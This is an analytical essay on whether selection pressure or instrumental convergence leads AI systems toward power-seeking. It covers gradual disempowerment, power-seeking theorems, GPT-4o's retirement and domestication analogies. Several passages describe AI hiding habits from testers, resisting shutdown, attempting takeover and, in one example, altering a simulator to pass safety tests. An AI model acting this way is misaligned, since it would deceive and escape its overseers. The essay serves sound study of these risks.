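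The argument starts with a general AI that maintains itself. Its hardware wears out, so it needs replacement parts, and therefore mines, chemical plants and factories. The parts and their code vary, and they affect their surroundings in many small ways. Some of these effects happen to make it easier to produce more of the same parts, so those parts become more common. Hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies, and making it requires conditions that would kill a person. Over many rounds, the argument goes, the machinery's side effects would shift the environment towards what hardware needs and away from what people can survive. Proponents expect this to take less than 500 years.

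This avoids the dilemma because the harm comes from effects outside the AI's control, however well it plans and even if people approve of its goals. But a capable AI that cared about people would presumably notice the harm and correct it. Proponents reply that the AI can remove only the variants it detects, which leaves the others to spread.

The reply is too weak to show that extinction is certain. For everyone to die, undetected effects would have to add up to an enormous change in the environment, and people or machines could probably measure such a change even if they couldn't identify its causes. Digital copying is also very accurate, which may leave selection little variation to act on. Boudry and Friederich object that it is unclear where the mutations in AI evolution would come from. Above all, the argument assumes an AI that already runs mines and factories without human help. By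 that stage people would have handed over most of their power, and the argument doesn't explain why they would do so.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their incentive to look after people.

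Suppose that people's work produces 60% of the income a government can tax. A general strike threatens more than half of the government's revenue, which gives it good reason to negotiate. If AI comes to produce 95% of that income, the same strike threatens at most 5%. Striking has then lost most of its force, even though nobody has abolished the right to strike and no AI has opposed it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

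The selection comes from competition. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a state that does the same may fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that resist automation to lose out eventually to those that don't. This could happen without coordinated power-seeking by AI, and even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. Remedies in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

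In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. This is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to turn politics and culture against that resistance. But the absence of a goal strengthens Jedlička's objection. A process that nobody directs can't foresee a new law and prepare for it, so any countermove has to come from people and institutions that profit from the process, or from AI systems working for them.

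### Is gradual disempowerment power-seeking?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the usual argument, in which humanity loses its power because misaligned systems seek it. Gradual disempowerment could cause the same loss without any AI seeking power.

Since power-seeking need not involve power as a goal, a loose reading of the term would cover nearly everything in the scenario. A bank's AI may gain control over lending simply by being good at it. But on that reading, any employee who earns a promotion is also seeking power. It is more useful to ask what happens when the bank wants its decisions back:

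| What the lending AI does | Why the bank can't easily take over | Is the AI seeking power? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over everything at once | The bank dismissed its loan officers years ago | No, although the bank has lost power |
| Stores records in a form that only it can read | This design spread because banks found it hard to leave | Yes, in a minimal sense and without a goal |
| Invents reasons for delay | The AI expects to lose influence and acts to prevent it | Yes, as a means or an end |

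Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe resembles the bank that has no loan officers left. This is a different risk from AI power-seeking, though people could lose just as much. Defenders of the selection argument can cite it as a harmful result of competition, but not as evidence that AI systems will try to gain or hold control.

The distinction is less clear if institutions change too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states run by AI could come to optimize for their own persistence and power. Such a state would be seeking power, through planning done by its parts, even if none of the AI systems within it sought power themselves. Similarly, a company can pursue a monopoly although most of its employees only want to do their jobs.

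### Hiding from the people who select

Developers try to remove AI systems that show signs of seeking control, so a system that tends to seek control is more likely to survive if it hides the tendency. Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI development to breeding domestic animals, think this part of the selection argument is circular. An AI that understands how people choose between models might hide its selfishness to avoid rejection, but only if it were already selfish, and selection was supposed to explain how it became selfish. If natural selection produces the deception, they add, it has to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

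One reply is that concealment could begin as an accident. Hendrycks gives the example of the killdeer, a bird that draws predators away from its nest by pretending to be injured. Selection can produce such behaviour without malice or a plan, just as some viruses evade the immune system by changing their surface proteins. In a large population of AI systems, a few may happen to avoid looking dangerous. People would switch these off less often, so the trait would become more common.

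The agent that learned to keep overnight jobs running could pass a safety test without intending to deceive the testers. If they give it only ten-minute jobs, they won't see its habit of overriding interruptions, which appears after several hours. Asking about its plans wouldn't reveal the habit either, because it could honestly answer that it only means to finish the job.

A small calculation shows how far such accidents can spread. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 90 have the habit and show it in tests, while 10 have it but don't show it. Each round of testing removes 90% of the models that show the habit:

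| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without the habit | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Models that show the habit in tests | 90 | 9 | 0.9 on average |
| Models with the habit that don't show it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all models that have the habit | 10% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Share of models with the habit that don't show it | 10% | 53% | 92% |

Testing makes the habit much rarer, but nearly all the remaining cases are ones the test can't detect. The share of all models with these hidden cases rises only from 1% to 1.1%. To spread further, the habit also has to help the models that have it. Suppose it lets them finish more jobs, so that each leaves 1.2 times as many copies as a model without it. Starting with 10 models against 900, they would outnumber the rest after 25 generations.

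Accidental concealment doesn't presuppose selfishness, so the charge of circularity fails against it. Boudry and Friederich's demand for a long build-up without an effective response is harder to meet. Twenty-five generations of commercial models would take years, and one overnight test could expose the habit at any time. But within training, each round of updates can act as a generation, so a habit that earns reward and escapes the developers' checks could become established much sooner.

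Accidental concealment also fails easily when testers change their methods. The overnight agent passes short tests but fails long ones. To keep passing, a system would have to work out what the testers were looking for and have some reason to care about the result. Hendrycks's human examples involve this more flexible deception. He argues that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it because some people restrain themselves when others might catch them. But those people already want something that they expect to lose if they are punished.

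A schemer would have such a reason, and so might a fitness-seeker, but training could produce either without a long history of increasingly selfish models. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian, while admitting that this would be little comfort if one led to catastrophe. Whether these cases count as Darwinian matters less than the fact that they bring goals back into the argument. An account of AI that outwits its selectors has to explain why the AI has a lasting aim and why that aim still guides it when the tests change. Critics raise the same questions about the instrumental argument.

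### GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed in use longer because people wanted to keep it, which didn't require the model to want anything. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Some had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's second removal, it said it had brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models.

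The retirement then happened in stages. Under OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations could keep using it in their customised chatbots for some extra weeks. Other companies' software could still reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

| Date | What happens to GPT-4o |
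|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying subscribers |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT again |
| 3 April 2026 | Business, enterprise and education customers lose it in their customised chatbots |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled end of API access to its earliest version |
| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled end of API access to the model |

The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, and people did all the planning. Some are still campaigning. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a proposal one supporter published in October, which asks OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that others could run it.

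Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would grow attached to charming AIs and react with outrage to suggestions of destroying them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful and even sycophantic, and that nothing in this process would make it want to dominate. GPT-4o fits that description well, but its return suggests that pleasing people can make a system harder to remove, even if it was selected for submissive behaviour.

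It is less clear that the people-pleasing style caused the return. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users were also upset about losing that later model and thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. Perhaps people protest at losing any model they are used to. If so, familiarity would help every popular model about equally and would not select for a particular style.

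OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, though restricting it to paying subscribers must have kept the figure down. Protest had delayed the model's retirement but had not given the model any control over the company's decision, and it had no way to respond when its supporters failed to prevent it from being retired. If OpenAI released the weights, the model's survival would no longer depend on one company. Its style could also survive if developers copied it in later models to avoid another protest.

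## Does selection lead to catastrophic power-seeking or only to mild forms of it?

Even if power is useful and systems that are hard to remove spread, neither the instrumental convergence argument nor the selection argument establishes how far AI power-seeking will go. User protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, for example, which is far less power than control over humanity. Selection stops favouring more power-seeking once a further increase loses a system more copies than it gains, and that point may come early. An agent that plans could go further, because it can aim at a large payoff that no system has ever received.

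### Three claims about power

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

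Bostrom presents Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

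Showing that AI power-seeking would be catastrophic takes a further argument, because Goal Pursuit implies nothing about how much power an agent will pursue. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that states, too, may seek power without destroying every competitor if they give even modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

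Defenders of the catastrophic claim often appeal to misalignment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely, but an AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned and harmless. Catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or values something else enough to outweigh it. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o Russell's goal and asked whether it would infect people, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since a model can condemn a harmful plan in conversation and still cheat when a task rewards cheating.

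### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the instrumental argument on a mathematical footing. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Their measure of the power that a state *s* gives an agent is:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

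V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state itself, because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions.

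The theorems compare how many reward functions make each action optimal. One can shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states and check which action is best after each shuffle. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything available after another action, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions.

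In one small environment, the agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, which together contain three states where it can stay forever. If it cares about its average reward over an unlimited time, shutting down can be best only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than each of the other three. When the four rewards are all different, only a quarter of shuffles put the highest one there. Turner and Tadepalli could therefore raise the lower bound on the share of shuffles that favour staying on from half to three quarters. The bound rises further with more places to stay. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Turner said he thought very few objective functions would avoid catastrophe if an AI picked the best outcome from everything it could bring about.

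Thorstad thinks the theorems don't support that conclusion. They concern avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an AI already has a dangerous goal, because it explains why people couldn't turn the AI off. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will also accumulate resources at others' expense. By their definition, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

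His next objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, where they could count sheep forever. A clever agent would presumably notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states, which the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relied on, no longer predicts what the agent will do. Turner's defenders could answer that staying switched on gives access to outcomes that differ in ways an agent is likely to care about. This seems right, but it assumes something about the agent's goals.

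Thorstad also doubts that shuffling rewards shows much about real agents. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped is possible, but he could not easily have become that person, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make it more likely that he would have. As with retargetability, a forecast about a trained system depends on which values its training was likely to produce.

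A different theorem concerns taking resources from others. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among regions of the universe, one of which contains humanity. Suppose the difference between the best and worst state of the human region is worth at most 10 units to the agent. If stripping that region would bring in 12 units elsewhere, the agent's best plan takes resources from it. An agent that cares somewhat about people would therefore still take their resources if the gain were large enough. Thorstad answers that designers could give the human region a high weight, in which case the agent would move resources towards people. The strength of this reply depends on how well training can instil such a weight.

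### Which kinds of power converge?

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two options, we could predict nothing, since Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options, or a series of choices, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

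Sia's bias towards having more choices later appears in a game that offers one of five prizes each day and ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best, so she waits with a probability of 80%. This bias differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so if she picks a whole plan in advance, she will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better cognition.

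Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent doesn't act irrationally by dropping a goal, because it no longer has the goal that the change would frustrate.

Gallow's result depends on how he samples Sia's desires. She may value each complete course of events independently of the others, so she can prefer making paperclips while poor to becoming rich and then making the same number. An agent that cared only about the number of paperclips would be more predictable. Convergence on resources therefore requires some assumption about what agents care about, and Gallow calls for empirical work on that.

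Tarsney is more sympathetic to the instrumental argument. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every prospect the other does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. Real choices rarely fit this definition, because most options rule out some prospects that the alternatives offer. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices without further information about the agent's goals.

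His proof compares two positions, which are easy to follow with four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Which position is better depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please:

| Agent's goals | Best expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Best expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
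|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The difficulty does not arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent can do better by its own standards, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out, for example, a quiet life. He also notes that power in his sense need not come at others' expense, though it probably will when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

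### The same steps for selection

The selection argument also has to get from an advantage to a catastrophe, and each step needs its own evidence:

| Instrumental argument | Selection argument | What could block the step |
|---|---|---|
| Power would help with many goals | Power-seeking would raise fitness in many environments | Customers or regulators may punish it |
| Many agents will pursue power | Power-seeking will spread | The trait may never arise, or retraining may remove it |
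| They will pursue it to a catastrophic degree | It will spread to a catastrophic degree | Further increases may lower fitness |

As the Price equation showed, a trait that raises fitness can still die out if enough of the copies lose it. Even if the trait spreads to every system, it can remain mild. For example, every accounting program on the market might be tedious to replace, yet none might resist a customer who insisted on switching. Many mild cases could still add up to a serious loss of human influence, as in gradual disempowerment, but that would be a different kind of catastrophe from a takeover.

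Fitness also resembles power in that nobody can rank traits by it in the abstract. Tarsney's two positions change places when the agent's goals change, and two AI systems can change places when their environment does. Suppose one system stores a bank's records in a format that only it can read, and a rival uses an open format. The numbers of copies they leave might look like this:

| Environment | Closed format | Open format |
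|---|---|---|
| Banks choose by the first year's price | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Regulators require banks to be able to switch within a month | 0.8 | 1.1 |

These numbers are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact size. Whether the closed format is "fitter" depends on who is buying and under what rules. A claim that selection favours power-seeking in general therefore has to hold in the environments that AI systems will face, including any that people create in response to earlier power-seeking.

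Selection also has a counterpart to absolute power, which is a system's full control over its own copying. A system with such control would have high fitness under almost any buyers and rules, because they could no longer affect it. But seeking this control is a different trait from having it. Systems that seek it and fail may no longer be copied at all, and these failures lower the average fitness of systems that seek it.

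### A peak at moderate power-seeking

Let x be the degree to which a system seeks power, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as possible, and suppose that its fitness is:

fitness = 1 + 0.6x − 0.5x²

The term 0.6x is the benefit, which may arise because a more entrenched system is harder to replace. The term 0.5x² is the disadvantage, which starts small but grows quickly as owners become suspicious and the system spends more effort securing its position.

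| Degree of power-seeking (x) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 1.135 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.1 |

A small increase in x changes fitness at a rate of 0.6 − x. Below 0.6, a version that seeks slightly more power than its predecessor leaves more copies, so x rises over the generations. Above 0.6, a version that seeks slightly less power leaves more copies, so x settles at 0.6.

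Systems that seek as much power as possible decline in a population that also contains moderate systems. A study comparing only the two ends of the table would miss this. It would find that selection favours extreme power-seeking, because a system that seeks as much power as possible leaves 10% more copies than one that seeks none.

The peak at 0.6 does not guarantee safety, however, because the scale is arbitrary and a system at that level could already be dangerous if it ran something important. Selection near the peak is also weak. Systems at 0.8 leave only about 2% fewer copies than those at 0.6, so the ratio of the first group to the second takes about 40 generations to halve. If one extreme system could cause a catastrophe, a moderate average would not rule one out.

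The peak can also move. If the penalty for power-seeking falls from 0.5x² to 0.4x², the peak rises to 0.75. At 0.3x² it reaches 1, and selection then favours as much power-seeking as possible. The penalty depends largely on how quickly people notice power-seeking and how firmly they respond, and entrenched systems might weaken both detection and response. Moderate power-seeking could then change the environment so that selection favours more of it. This feedback is the best reason to doubt that selection would stay at a moderate level, but it needs evidence, since people who notice entrenchment may become more vigilant and raise the penalty instead.

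### If full control pays enormously

The curve leaves out full takeover, the possibility that seems most relevant to catastrophe. A system that took full control of the world's computers could make as many copies of itself as it liked. Suppose a successful attempt leads to 1,000 copies, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and people delete any system whose attempt fails. The average is then 10 copies per attempt, far more than the 1.18 at the moderate peak.

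A planner that wanted copies of itself could do this calculation and make an attempt even if nobody had tried before, but selection responds only to payoffs that have already occurred. Among systems at x = 0.6, those that go slightly further leave fewer copies, and the enormous payoff at the end doesn't help them until they reach it. If 50 systems made an attempt, there is about a 60% chance that all of them would fail, and selection would then have removed 50 systems with a tendency to try. Selection could favor trying only after an attempt had succeeded, and by then the catastrophe that the selection argument was supposed to predict would already have happened.

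Blind variation could still find the payoff by luck. If each of a thousand independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But 1% is a high estimate for a system that hasn't planned anything, and people would probably change their defences before hundreds of attempts had been made.

Selection could also lead to full control gradually if it favored each step. A system might gain copies by controlling one company's servers, then more by controlling its budget, then its suppliers. Training can also reward a simulated takeover. If an AI is rewarded for overpowering all its rivals in a strategy game, training strengthens whatever led to victory, even though nobody has lost any real control. Whether this habit would carry over to the real world again depends on how it generalizes. The selection argument for extreme power-seeking therefore requires either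 a path on which selection favors each step or a substitute reward in training. The instrumental argument requires neither, provided that the agent can plan and its goals make the attempt worthwhile.

### Selection may produce planners

Defenders of the selection argument can reply that selection will produce foresight. Evolution produced people who can plan, though it involves no planning. Companies already want AI that handles long projects, so they are likely to keep and copy systems that plan well. Thorstad, though a critic of the power-seeking theorems, gives this reply some support when he notes that success on a simple training task may require a complex internal structure.

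This reply is plausible, and it removes the limit at x = 0.6, since a planner can behave moderately while that works best and still act on a rare opportunity. But it makes the argument depend on goals again, including Thorstad's question of whether the planner wants control badly enough. Suppose two planners each value success in taking control at 1 and failure at 0. One that expects 0.9 from carrying on peacefully will make an attempt only when the chance of success exceeds 90%, while one that expects 0.1 needs only a chance above 10%. Selection for good planning doesn't determine which of these planners people get, since both may leave the same number of copies until an opportunity arises.

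*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to expect catastrophe from a sufficiently capable planner. It considers an agent that optimizes a fixed objective that is defined by outcomes and only approximates what its designer wants. Random or simple behaviour is safe in this model. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, just falls over. But a very capable agent can reach strange outcomes that score well on the objective yet are terrible for people. In the paper's example, an AI that runs a power grid has the goal of reducing outages while passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that it still passes.

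They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest. D measures the distance between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated objective, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If acceptable performance is 0.5, optimizing the unrelated objective achieves 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the limit is 2.3 million bits, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues believe that the requirement is vastly larger, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value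 of any other. They argue that generalizing between similar outcomes is unlikely to reduce the requirement much, but they analyse only a simplified form of such generalization, so the size of the requirement remains uncertain.

They also prove that an agent with a poor objective can still be better than no agent if its capabilities are suitably limited. Selection could make that limit hard to keep, because a company that limits its planner may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Competition could then push capability past the safe level even if seeking power had never helped any system get copied.

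## What if humans decide which AI systems are copied?

Competition can push developers towards more capable planners, but people still choose which systems to train, release, buy and retire. Few of them would knowingly choose a system that seeks power over them. This objection barely weakens the instrumental argument, which is about what an AI with a given goal will do, regardless of who chose the goal. But it is the most serious objection to the selection argument, because people who select against power-seeking can cancel any advantage it brings.

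### A drive that AI never had to evolve

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made an early version of the objection in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people link intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain it, but that intelligence itself doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who are presumably no more intelligent, often fight each other for mates. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them. Zador and LeCun see no reason for AI systems to have such instincts, since they never went through natural selection.

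Zador and LeCun's objection, that AI has no survival instinct because it didn't evolve by natural selection, doesn't refute the instrumental argument. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because its goal is to keep playing chess, which requires no survival instinct. According to the selection argument, however, their premise is false. People copy some AI systems and drop others, so AI does undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, and Zador and LeCun agree that natural selection produces survival instincts. Defending their conclusion therefore requires showing that the kind of selection AI undergoes doesn't produce them.

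### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich try to show this with Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Instead of sorting populations into Darwinian and non-Darwinian, it places them along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals reproduce and how far success depends on their own traits rather than luck. AI systems lie some way from typical organisms on at least four dimensions:

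| Dimension | Typical organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Often deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of each step | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Selection | Blind | By people who can foresee some of the results |

The first three differences affect how well selection can build up complicated traits. For example, when companies borrow each other's improvements, lines of descent mix, so selection has fewer distinct lineages to act on. But borrowing can also help a trait spread, since companies are likely to copy a design that makes customers reluctant to leave.

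Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the fourth difference. They note that Darwin introduced natural selection through animal breeding. Some breeders aim for a particular result, while others simply keep the animals they like best and change the breed unintentionally. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, as they do in the wild, but the breeders' wishes enormously affect which traits result. Many dogs were under strong selection for meekness and obedience, which are nearly the opposite of selfishness, and people often killed dogs that attacked humans or kept them from breeding.

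The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that current AI systems easily meet it. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. They add that a domesticated system need not be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would also be domesticating them.

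Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he defines selection broadly but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. He argues that AI undergoes natural selection because it meets Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets. He then predicts that AI will be selfish, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild organisms. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they argue that it greatly affects what evolves.

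The charge succeeds against the general claim that selection favours selfish AI. A spaniel's friendliness helps to spread its genes, so it comes close to counting as selfish on Hendrycks's definition, but nobody has reason to fear it. The charge is less effective against his example of an AI so embedded in daily work that people leave it switched on, because people can end up with a system that is hard to remove without wanting one. Breeders who select for one trait can get another along with it. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Similarly, even if people choose which AI systems are copied, they may not have chosen, or even noticed, every trait those systems have.

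### What developers select

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining what is selected. In nature, whole organisms live or die, and an animal that can't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation is fundamental. AI developers select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably give useful results. None of these criteria rewards a system for persisting. It may also be unclear what would persist, because many products combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop.

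Drexler therefore expects AI to have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that it applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He still sees serious dangers. Systems that people select for being pleasing could weaken human judgement, as social media feeds already do. Survival-oriented behaviour could also arise through imitation of human text, reinforcement learning, or economic pressure on companies and their AI. Drexler regards these risks as contingent, so developers can reduce them by changing the conditions that create them.

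This is a good argument against expecting a deep survival drive, but the selection argument doesn't depend on one. People can keep some systems longer than others, as they did with GPT-4o, even if no developer measures persistence. The argument also applies to the fleets of AI systems Drexler describes, which pool what they learn so that knowledge and habits outlast any single copy. A habit that makes the whole fleet harder to replace could persist in the same way.

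### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They warn of AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of the second. It produced parasites, and then parasites that lived off those parasites, although nobody had set out to produce either.

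Both sides therefore accept that breeding and blind evolution have different results, but they disagree about whether breeders can stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI development with animal breeding. It says that farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals.

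Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for playing strength. The programs now far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control. The example shows that ability can grow without any wish to escape. But it is a poor test of the biologists' worry, because skill at chess doesn't help a program influence the people who decide whether to keep it. An AI that can write software, persuade people and recognise a test has abilities that could help it do so.

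Müller and his co-authors also object that no single breeder is in charge. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, companies and criminals can all copy and modify it, and each group selects for different things. A developer may select for docility, and a platform may later select for holding users' attention or evading filters. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without much thought, and breeds diverged because their owners wanted different things. He compares an AI bred for addictiveness to a cigarette, which is harmful because a company wanted it to sell.

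Selection by many humans is not blind, and their varied preferences make it less likely that every AI will evolve the same vice. However, some preferences are widely shared. Nearly every seller benefits when customers find it hard to leave. If sellers choose designs for that reason, their deliberate selection will make AI systems more entrenched, as the selection argument predicts, regardless of whether the company or the process is to blame.

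Boudry and his critics also disagree about how to interpret current research, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions become the parents of further versions. Müller and his co-authors regard it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry considers it breeding, because the agents reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming problems that humans chose.

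Boudry published a short version of his case in Quillette in May, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then another as a commentary in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, which could lead to an ecosystem scenario. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a grave danger does not justify delaying measures against it.

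In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, but he finds this normal because breeders judged dogs that way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He distrusts the precautionary principle because it ignores the harm of doing without a technology, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. The comparison with dogs is limited, because a dog that is gentle in the yard is usually gentle in the house, while an AI system may have read about how developers select systems and may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

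### Going feral

Domesticated animals that regain control of their own reproduction go feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, confirms that domestication can be reversed. Boudry and Friederich agree that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous if they began to copy themselves without supervision and the copies varied. Boudry thinks this is bound to happen at some point, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

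He doesn't expect a catastrophe, though. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades, and neither side has won for good. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Domesticated AI could also help people hunt down feral AI. One of his readers adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit the traits people bred into their ancestors. By the same reasoning, newly feral AI would start out fairly docile. How long it stayed docile would depend on how much its copies varied and how fast it reproduced, which software can do far faster than dogs.

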